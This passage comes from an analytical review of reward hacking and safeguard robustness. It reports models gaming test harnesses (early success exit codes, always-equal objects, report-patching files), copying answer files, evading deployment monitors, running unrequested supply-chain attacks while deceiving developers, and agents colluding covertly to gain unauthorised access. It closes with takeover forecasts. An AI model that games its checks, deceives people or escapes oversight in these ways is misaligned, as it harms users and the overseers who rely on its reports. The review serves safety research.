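The disabled tests could also be explained by models misbehaving on long, unsupervised runs. Most reinforcement learning tasks are long and unsupervised, while most everyday use involves short tasks and frequent corrections, so the two explanations predict similar behavior. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a third explanation. As Astral Codex Ten understands him, some training tasks have automatic checkers that a model can hack, while others have looser, rubric-based graders that it can only flatter. Models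 correctly see that people are more like the looser graders, so they misbehave toward people in subtler ways.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models for deception, ran the most direct test of reward-seeking. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about coding style. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If a copy's coding style depended on what it had read about the grader, the model was adjusting its work to please the grader.

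They repeated this with versions of o3 from different stages of its training. Rogero reports that o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. The results of contests between other parties, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever its documents described. In a separate demonstration, a late version of o3 answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after a nearby note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones.

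This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to try to satisfy its grader, even against the user's wishes. It doesn't show that finished products do the same in ordinary conversation, because the researchers used versions of o3 without safety training and tested them on tasks that look like tests. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the result doesn't settle his claim about where they do it.

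Anthropic also searched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for internal signals that the model expects a grade. These signals were weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments, which fits his theory. Suppressing them reduced some habits that graders reward, mostly in style and presentation. Training in environments that looked more like ordinary use also changed how the model wrote code but hardly weakened the signals, so expecting a grade can't be the only cause.

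Researchers could test the competing explanations by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score, on short and long runs, and with and without a person checking in. Experiments on Hacker-Opus cover part of this test, since adding a grader changed the model's answers to requests it had otherwise refused. But Hacker-Opus was deliberately trained to behave badly, so the result may not hold for commercial models.

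Even if Nostalgebraist is right, the boundary he describes gives limited protection. Many users already give their agents a target and let them run until they reach it, which makes ordinary work look like a graded episode. Many safeguards are also checks that a model can notice, such as a test suite, an output filter or a monitor that flags bad behaviour. A model that pursues scores flexibly has a reason to defeat any safeguard that keeps it from getting a good grade. Hacker-Opus repeatedly tried to get around the monitoring that Anthropic uses for deployed models so that it could cheat on a task.

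## Cases where exploits went unfound or safeguards held

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a commercial model, left some loopholes in its training environments unused. The paper also describes an experiment in which a later model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable, and this led to other misbehaviour.

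The researchers studied three ways a program can cheat on programming tasks: ending the test run early with a code that means success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with, and adding a file that changes the test report before the scorer reads it. All three were available in Sonnet 3.7's training environments, but the model used none of them there. To study what happens when a model does use them, the researchers first had to teach it the tricks, by training it on invented documents or describing them in its instructions.

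### Why an open loophole can stay unused

As the Countdown-Code runs suggested, reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model actually tries. In the simplest version, where the model has one adjustable number for each possible output y, the average push that training gives to y on each attempt is

$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces y, r(y) is the reward for y, and r̄ is the model's current average reward.

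A hack that the model almost never produces therefore gets almost no reinforcement. Reinforcement also depends on how far the hack's reward exceeds the average. Suppose an honest solution and a hack both earn 1 and a failure earns 0. When the model succeeds at 20% of its tasks, a hack beats the average by 0.8. When it succeeds at 95%, the same hack beats the average by only 0.05 and is reinforced a sixteenth as much. This may partly explain why Gui saw more models searching for leaked fixes on tasks where their scores varied a lot.

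*SimHack* builds this kind of tie into its programming environments, where passing the full tests and passing the loophole's weaker check earn the same 3 points. In one environment, the instructions name a function that will judge the solution but never show it, so the model can write its own. In the other, the instructions ask for minimal code that passes a few visible examples, and the loophole check runs only those examples. The second loophole is presumably easier to find by accident, since a program that handles only the visible examples is enough, while the first requires the model to think of writing the judging function itself.

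Sonnet 3.7 was not generally honest. It invented the summary of a missing article and cheated on impossible tests more than later Claude models. It probably failed to learn these three hacks because it hardly ever tried them, and Anthropic's documents were enough to remove that protection. Later models may read about such tricks during pretraining, including in Anthropic's paper, unless developers filter the text.

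### Hunting for loopholes before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that developers at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, noticed in early experiments that their model tended to hack, for instance by finding a published fix and building its own patch from it. They added training examples meant to discourage this and cleaned up the environments. Then they had a separate "hack agent" attack every environment, checking known exploits and looking for new ones. After each round they tightened the cleanup and access restrictions and ran the agent again, until it found no working exploit in any environment.

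This is better evidence than a lack of reported exploits, because an agent was deliberately looking for them. But the developers stopped when one particular agent found nothing. If that agent has a 10% chance of finding a certain leak each time it runs, it will miss the leak in five straight rounds 59% of the time, and a long training run makes many more attempts than an audit. Finding no leaks also doesn't show that the trained model never gamed its tests. The Countdown-Code run on clean data, where hacking stayed near zero, comes closer to showing that, but it was a short run with one small model.

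### Ordinary compilers and a proven one

The best-studied safeguards that withstood a search come from ordinary software. A compiler translates a human-written program into instructions for a processor, and its success is defined by an exact rule that the instructions must do what the program specifies.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The hard part was writing programs with only one correct meaning, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, which a compiler may handle in any way.

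Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code, though these were mature tools with large test suites. Adding random programs to those suites hardly changed the share of the compilers' code that the tests exercised, so the bugs could not be detected from this common measure of thorough testing.

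Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the optimizing stages of CompCert, where the other compilers had many. CompCert's developers had written a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. Csmith did find six faults that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in a front end that the proof did not cover. Two more faults came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number, and the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the resulting code. There were also a few crashes. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler, and six CPU-years of further testing turned up no wrong code.

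Regehr, who had helped to build Csmith, later put a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert, one of them with a difficult new optimization switched on. He found no miscompilation. A million clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in a million, and that bound applies only to the kind of program Csmith writes. In the same test, with optimizations switched off, GCC made one error and Clang made none. Csmith also doesn't learn from near misses as an attacker would. The main reason to trust CompCert's proven parts is therefore the proof, and the testing shows that it proved the right property.

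Later faults fit the same pattern. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examine everything that the compiler's proof takes for granted. They list two bugs in unproven code. One printed the inputs of a rare instruction in the wrong order, and the other copied memory incorrectly on four types of processor because of a mistaken test. They also found wrong descriptions of which registers (a processor's small internal stores) certain operations overwrite. These errors apparently caused no harm, but someone could have added a new optimization, proved it correct, and still got wrong code.

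People rely on CompCert where errors have serious consequences. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how engineers use it for nuclear plant control software and strictly avoid its unproven extensions.

### When someone attacks the proof checker

CompCert's proof depends on Coq, the program that checks it. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug in Coq every year. They aren't very worried, because CompCert's designers wouldn't deliberately exploit such a bug, and it is very unlikely that they would hit one by accident and let through a bad optimization without anyone noticing. This is a good argument when the authors are honest, but it doesn't hold for a system that gets a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof.

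In 2026 several people deliberately attacked Lean, a newer proof checker. In July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. A security notice on Openwall (2026) reports that the proof passed both Lean's kernel (the small core that checks every proof) and Nanoda, an independently written checker. The kernel mishandled one kind of definition. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Nanoda didn't share this flaw, but one proof can exploit both a flaw in the kernel and an unrelated one in Nanoda.

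If two unrelated checkers each wrongly accept one random bad proof in a million, both will accept about one in a trillion. That estimate assumes that bad proofs arise by chance, so adding a second checker would not stop someone who builds a proof to exploit flaws in both.

An earlier Lean release note credits a person working with GPT-5.6 Sol with finding another kernel flaw, though a proof exploiting it would not have passed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean accepted a bogus proof of the theorem because of a flaw outside the kernel. Lean's developers fixed all three flaws.

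Attacking a proven program has turned up fewer flaws than attacking the checker. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before a Claude agent attacked the program, so that the agent wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that run software on many altered inputs, for about 19 hours, and wrote 48 attack files by hand. In more than 105 million runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found one in the Lean runtime, the unproven software that every Lean program needs, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no proof covered.

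A proof also guarantees only the property that was stated. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The specification is a proxy for the intended behavior, much like a test suite, although a person can at least read it.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software while an automatic prover checked it against 49,280 conditions. Some mistakes survived, including an encoder for a new type of encryption that was correct for only one of its possible settings and a key-derivation step that passed every condition with its parts in the wrong order. An agent also bypassed one weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI agents write verified checkers, and machines check the code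 and the proofs, correctness depends on the specifications, which agents also write.

People can also disagree about where the proven part ends. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) gives Symbolic Software's side of one such dispute. Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries, and CE Labs answered that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. If a company can move the boundary after each discovery, no discovery can disprove its claim. This objection doesn't apply to the CompCert results, because anyone could see which parts had a proof before Csmith tested them.

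### Removing a class of flaw

Few systems have a proof like CompCert's, but a design change can remove a whole class of flaws with less work. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a database command by pasting in text that a visitor typed. If the database reads part of that text as a command, it carries it out. For years, experts told programmers to clean up every piece of text before using it, but large applications have hundreds of places where someone can forget to do so.

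Google changed the function that sends queries to one of its main databases so that it no longer accepts ordinary text (Christoph Kern, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, 2024). The function accepts only a special type of value, which programmers can assemble from trusted pieces such as fragments written in the program itself. A visitor's text has to be sent separately, as data. If a programmer tries to paste it into the query, the program doesn't compile.

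Kern calls SQL injection "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. A related flaw, cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. By 2024 the total number of these flaws in all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits, whereas ten years earlier each large Google application had tens of them a year. The flaws that remained were partly due to old components that were still exempt. These figures are Google's own and count only the flaws that people found. Other companies' software provides a rough comparison, and both flaws were still near the top of a 2023 ranking of its most stubborn weaknesses.

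Safe design reduces the amount of code that people have to trust. *Safe Coding*, another Google paper, explains that experts still have to check the few components that handle risky operations, while the compiler checks everything else. Google (2025) reports about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities for a given amount of code in Android's Rust, a language that checks memory access, than in its C and C++.

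Agents that fix their plan before reading outside text apply the same remedy to prompt injection.

### Four reasons an exploit goes unused

Google's overview of its security practices contains a good illustration of how differently safeguards respond to effort. A code sent to the user's phone stopped 100% of automated bots, 99% of bulk phishing and 66% of targeted attacks. In a year-long study that covered targeted phishing, nobody who used only a security key fell for it. A targeted attacker can talk someone into reading out a code. A security key answers only the genuine website's address, so the user has nothing to read out. (An attacker may still get in another way, for example by taking over the computer.)

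The cases in this section and earlier ones involve four kinds of protection:

| Why nobody used the exploit | Example | What happens as the search grows |
|---|---|---|
| It lay off the search's path | The ring trap, which KataGo's self-play never found | More of the same search may not help, but a search aimed at the flaw can find it quickly |
| The search never tried it | The three test hacks in Sonnet 3.7's training | Protection weakens with every attempt, and can vanish once the model learns of the trick |
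| It cost more than honest work | The two trivial tasks on which no model in Gui's test looked for a leaked fix | Depends on whether cheating or honest work gets cheaper faster |
| It did not exist | CompCert's proven stages; SQL injection through Google's restricted query function | Protection does not weaken, within the limits of the proof or design |

The first two are easy to confuse. A hack that the model produces once in a million attempts will turn up if training goes on long enough. But neither side in KataGo's self-play had a reason to set the trap, so more games of the same kind might never have revealed it. To find out whether a flaw is out of reach, developers therefore learn more from changing the search's objective than from running the same search for longer.

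A more capable model finds exploits more easily, but it also solves more tasks honestly, and as its success rate rises, training pushes it less toward cheating. The danger is greatest on tasks it can cheat on but can't solve honestly. Outside attackers have no honest alternative, so for them only the difficulty of finding an exploit matters. The classifiers that held out against jailbreakers for thousands of hours made exploits harder to find, but attackers with more time or better tools can still find them.

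An unused exploit is not always good news, either, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had left a simpler cheat unused.

Only a safeguard with no flaw holds against a search of any strength. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a safeguard is flawless, because the flaw may just be hard to reach. Ruling out a flaw takes a proof, a check of every case, or a design that leaves the attacker no way to act, and each of these depends on parts that someone has to trust.

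### Why these cases are hard to find

Researchers have little reason to write up a training run in which nothing went wrong. The loopholes that Sonnet 3.7 did not exploit are on record because Anthropic needed to explain why it had to teach a model the hacks. Regehr reported his two million uneventful programs in a blog post. Many more runs like these have probably gone unreported.

Some successes get plenty of publicity because companies that sell secure software want customers to hear about them. A company may also be slow to mention a flaw in its own product. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by testing CompCert with the tool that had found bugs in ten other compilers, and by publishing both the faults they found and the stages where they found none.

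## How far the evidence extends to more capable systems

People who apply the adversarial premise to advanced AI are talking about systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to extrapolate from weaker ones. It helps to split the extrapolation into parts. A system exploits a safeguard if the safeguard has a flaw, the system finds the flaw, and the system then uses it. The chance of an exploit in one episode is therefore

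$$P(\text{exploit}) = F \times A \times T$$

Here F is the chance that the safeguard has a flaw, A is the chance that the system finds it, and T is the system's tendency to use a flaw it has found. Greater capability should raise A, but it could raise or lower F and T.

Suppose that a safeguard has a flaw in 40% of episodes, and that a system finds 10% of these flaws and uses half of those it finds. It then exploits the safeguard in 2% of episodes. Its successor finds 90% of flaws, but the developers have halved the number of flaws and cut the tendency to use them to a fifth. The rate is now 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.8%, so the better search has cancelled almost all of the tenfold reduction from the other two changes. Once a system finds practically every flaw, better search can't raise the rate much further, and the rate depends only on how often flaws are present and how often the system uses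 them.

The formula doesn't account for how much harm an exploit does. Its parts also affect one another, since a system with no tendency to cheat seldom searches for ways to cheat.

### How many flaws remain

More capable systems will take on work that people can't easily check, and the proxies for success at such work are likely to be worse. Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, imagines a system that writes scientific papers and reasons better than the people judging them, who may not be able to tell a real discovery from a made-up one. He also considers a military system that must win a war while sparing civilians and respecting human rights. Its developers couldn't measure all of that directly, so they would probably have to train it on proxies.

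But capable systems can also help people find flaws, as Xiaomi's "hack agent" did before training, and some repairs need no advanced AI. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The sandbox followed common practice in public benchmarks, so the models could access the grader's files. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, but it found a file that listed the answers and copied them. After Thaman restricted access to files, verified each step and protected the grading code, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

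Thaman tested this only on finished models, and expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded a model for passing incomplete programming tests, which a program could fool in three ways. When about 40% of the model's answers were hacks, they closed two of the three loopholes and kept training. Within 60 steps, between 49% and 61% of its answers exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one they had left open.

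Switching to complete tests worked much better, reducing hacking to 3%. But when the researchers brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model had kept its ability to hack, so the complete tests reduced hacking only while they were in use.

### The ability to find flaws

Models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems. Their success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The security company Irregular tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easiest of these tasks rose from 14% for OpenAI's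 GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures were therefore poor evidence of how well the network would withstand the next generation of models.

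The test conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' protections was off. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the model fake connections from inside the network and skip part of the intended route. This makes the result a less reliable measure of skill, but the mistake was also a flaw that the builders had overlooked and the model exploited. Because AISI had told the models to break in, the test does not show whether they would do so unasked.

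Beigi and colleagues looked for a similar change during training. They trained models of different sizes on the same flawed tests with the same training budget. At the end, 8% of answers were hacks for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion. They also showed each model programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem, and asked whether the program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could exploit the test. From the smallest model to the largest, the models gave clear answers to all three questions for 10%, 62% and 78% of the programs.

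The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern, but three model sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steep but smooth rise. Any threshold must also depend on the loophole, because a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did not learn to hack the Countdown-Code puzzles on clean data. The result is still a warning to developers who test their environments on small models, because a test with the smallest model here would have made a badly flawed environment look almost safe.

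A more able model does not always hack more. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest on the questions, at 82%, but it hacked less than the other models that had been through similar instruction training.

### The tendency to use them

Dung argues that the risk might fall as systems become more capable, one reason being that they should better understand what people want. He argues that ChatGPT gave false or offensive answers partly because it had generalized poorly from human feedback, and that a more capable system might generalize better. Pope's argument about pretraining supports a similar conclusion.

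A model that can recognise a hack may still use it, though. In Beigi's experiment, the model was asked to reason about a fixed set of hacked programs during training. At step 40, its reasoning defended 82% of them as correct and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Over the same period, the model hacked much more often, and hacking still earned it more reward than solving the problem.

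Training methods appear to matter a great deal. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of episodes. R1-Zero, which went from the pretrained network straight to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The models differ in all of their later training, not only in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. V3's published rates for the four kinds of task are also puzzling. They are between 0.4% and 0.8%, but Thaman scored only about 60 steps per model in each kind, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.7%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the overall gap between the two models.

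Capability alone didn't determine how often models used exploits. The four models that completed the most tasks were Claude Opus 4.5, o3, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Claude models never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while o1 did in 6.8% of episodes and o3 in 11.8%.

Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly without changing the loopholes, and all 13 models cheated more. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases this small could be due to chance for any one model. A model's tendency to cheat therefore seems to depend on how hard the task is for that model. A more capable system should cheat less on today's tasks, but its users will probably give it harder ones.

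Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used a simulation to test for a more serious problem, supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks still happened occasionally.

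AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

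A completed attack requires both willingness and skill, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't show how much the tendency to attack changed. If both models had tried to attack in 46% of runs, and had succeeded as often as they did on Irregular's easiest tasks, they would have completed attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. Greater skill alone could therefore explain the whole increase. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and success on Irregular's medium tasks only doubled. AISI also found that Astra carried out unauthorized attack activities more often, so the tendency to attack probably rose too.

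By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in the company's tests of realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts from a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, and one of its flags was for extracting a credential and using it to read private messages.

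| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into Zero Energy when told to | Never | In every completed run |
| Irregular's easiest real-world hacking tasks | 14% | 63% |
| Completed supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Serious flags in simulated ordinary work | 73 | 34 |

Astra behaved better in ordinary work and worse in a hacking exercise. Nostalgebraist's theory about graded episodes roughly predicts this, but OpenAI and AISI also used different tests, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

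AISI's earlier tests for cheating on hacking exercises show no clear trend. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With a few hundred runs per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Some of the newest models do much better on other tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests. The same model broke into Zero Energy every time, so a model can be very good at finding flaws and still rarely use them.

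### What a low rate means over many episodes

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in Gray Swan's test was 0.8%, the same as the average that remained after Thaman's repairs. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the chance of at least one exploit at this rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{1000} \approx 99.97\%$$

The expected number of exploits over 1,000 episodes is eight, and a first exploit becomes more likely than not after 87 episodes. To keep the chance of any exploit below 5% over 1,000 episodes, developers would have to reduce the rate to about one in 19,500 episodes.

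They would also struggle to show that they had succeeded. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 episodes without an exploit. At Thaman's estimate of $5 to $50 per episode, the test would cost about $290,000 to $2.9 million. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had perfect scores on Thaman's standard tasks, but those scores are compatible with a true exploit rate of up to 1.3%.

Real episodes aren't independent. If the exploits all come from one unusual kind of task, users who set that task every day will see many, while users who never set it will see none. Developers can also add protection outside the model. A monitor that catches nine exploits in ten would reduce the rate of undetected exploits to 0.08%, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 episodes to about 55%. Most of the exploits would probably be minor, such as a copied answer, but even 0.08% is far too high for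 a safeguard whose first failure would be a disaster.

### Arguments about extrapolating

Dung argues from two early cases, ChatGPT and the racing boat that circled for points. He takes both to be failures of alignment, meaning that the system pursued the wrong goal, rather than failures of ability. Driving the course is easier than finding the loop that scored higher, and a less capable agent might have missed the loop and raced. He concludes from such cases that misalignment is hard to predict and hard to fix, that it can arise under different training methods, and that some degree of it is the default.

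He then asks how these features would change in more capable systems. A better optimizer finds subtler gaps between a reward and its purpose. He expects that, in the limit of a superintelligence, "every possible way to reward hack will actually be found." This claim goes further than the evidence. A system can miss a flaw that its search doesn't reach, as KataGo did in self-play, and a system that finds a way to hack may not use it.

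His stronger argument is that people might not be able to correct a more capable system. When a current system goes wrong, its developers retrain it or switch it off. A system pursuing the wrong goal would usually have a reason to prevent this, because it could no longer achieve the goal afterwards. If it also understood how people were training and testing it, it could behave well until it was powerful enough to resist them. Developers now learn about these failures mostly by trial and error, but after a failure like this they might not get a chance to try again. The argument doesn't require failures to become more frequent, because a single failure that nobody could reverse would be enough.

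Dung also sees reasons for optimism. Misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so there is less incentive to deploy them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly predicted in 2023 that customers and regulators would press for such systems to be removed. But customers only reject systems for failures they notice and mind. In Thaman's tests, o3 had both the second-highest success rate and the second-highest exploit rate.

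In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar rates the evidence for each step of the argument separately. She found strong evidence for specification gaming, but only sparse and debatable examples of systems learning a goal that matched the intended one in training and diverged from it later. For power-seeking, she found mostly conceptual arguments and formal proofs, and no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. She called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive".

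Hadshar also explains why abundant specification gaming doesn't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. To do large-scale harm, a wrong objective would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting, yet diverge extremely from what they wanted once the system was in use. The racing boat's objective fails the first condition, since anyone can see the boat going in circles. Hadshar acknowledges that her review is limited because she interviewed six researchers who worry about the risk and no sceptics. Several of the six said that experiments played only a small part in their concern.

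Some of the 2026 incidents bear on the evidence she found missing. She defines power-seeking as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers didn't intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had given them, but apparently to defeat a scorer, and several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. Their behavior is closer to power-seeking than anything in her review, though it doesn't include an effort to keep power.

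### Forecasts after the Hugging Face attack

Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers who trained Hacker-Opus, says that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large amounts of reinforcement learning and will probably get harder to eliminate as models get smarter. He expects that companies will need to attack their own training environments, monitor the records of training, and use methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the damage from hacks that slip through. His forecast therefore allows for the consequences of reward hacking to stay under control even if the hacking continues. Hacker-Opus is weak evidence for the forecast because the researchers compared one model before and after training, not models of different capability.

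Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, draws a more alarming conclusion. She compares the attack with the typical reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or read an answer file. The agents in the attack were supposed to be isolated, but they set up message boards, divided the work and sometimes gave up their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained a command disguised as a different one. Cotra feels that the attack is more than halfway from the earlier hacks to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

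Writing in August 2026, Cotra expected agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation within a company about six months later. Newer models might then join the operation and help to conceal it while the company handed over more of its work to them. She said she was not predicting a takeover within six months. Her forecast combines growth in agents' ability with growth in their ambition, and ambition is much harder to extrapolate. That extrapolation rests on a comparison between two points, and nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover.

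One reader suggested a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on a machine with no internet connection. The simpler explanation doesn't easily account for the agents that sacrificed their own tasks, since this couldn't have raised their scores. Even if it is right, a system that attacks other companies to finish a task is dangerous, but its misbehaviour should stop when the task does, and a properly isolated machine should contain it for longer.

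A commenter called suspected spinozist, writing about AI failures in general, argued that developers have seldom failed to align a system because the problem was technically too hard. Usually, the commenter said, they fixed it, had bad incentives, or could have fixed it with a little work, and the differences between models are evidence of this. Another participant agreed that no single case had been extremely hard, but thought that avoiding every such problem before release might be. Both may be right, since a company can repair each failure after discovering it and still be unable to prevent the next one. That is tolerable only as long as each failure is small enough to survive.

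Safety researchers disagree widely about how likely misalignment is to pose serious risks. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* cites an informal 2021 survey in which some put the chance below 5% and others above 95%.

### Results that would favour each reading

To test whether exploitation is a general effect of optimization, researchers would need to keep the loopholes the same and compare several generations of models on tasks that are equally hard for each. They could, for example, give each model tasks it can solve honestly half the time. If exploitation rose with every generation at every developer, it would be hard to blame particular mistakes.

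If the failures are engineering mistakes, later models tested without the filters should improve both in simulations like AISI's and in ordinary office work. Researchers should count attempted attacks separately from completed ones. Fewer attempts would show that the models' tendency to attack had fallen, but completed attacks could also fall because the target had become harder to attack.

The view that there is too little evidence would gain support if results continued to depend more on the test than on the model, as they do for Sol and Astra, or if models came to recognize tests so often that a low rate of misbehaviour meant little. Researchers can partly check for test recognition by comparing runs in which a model's reasoning or internal signals indicate that it suspects a simulation with runs in which they don't. If misbehaviour is concentrated in the runs without suspicion, the average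 rate understates the risk.

AISI says information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how a model behaves. But tests modelled on known incidents can reveal only known kinds of failure, and AISI calls detecting new kinds an urgent and open technical question.
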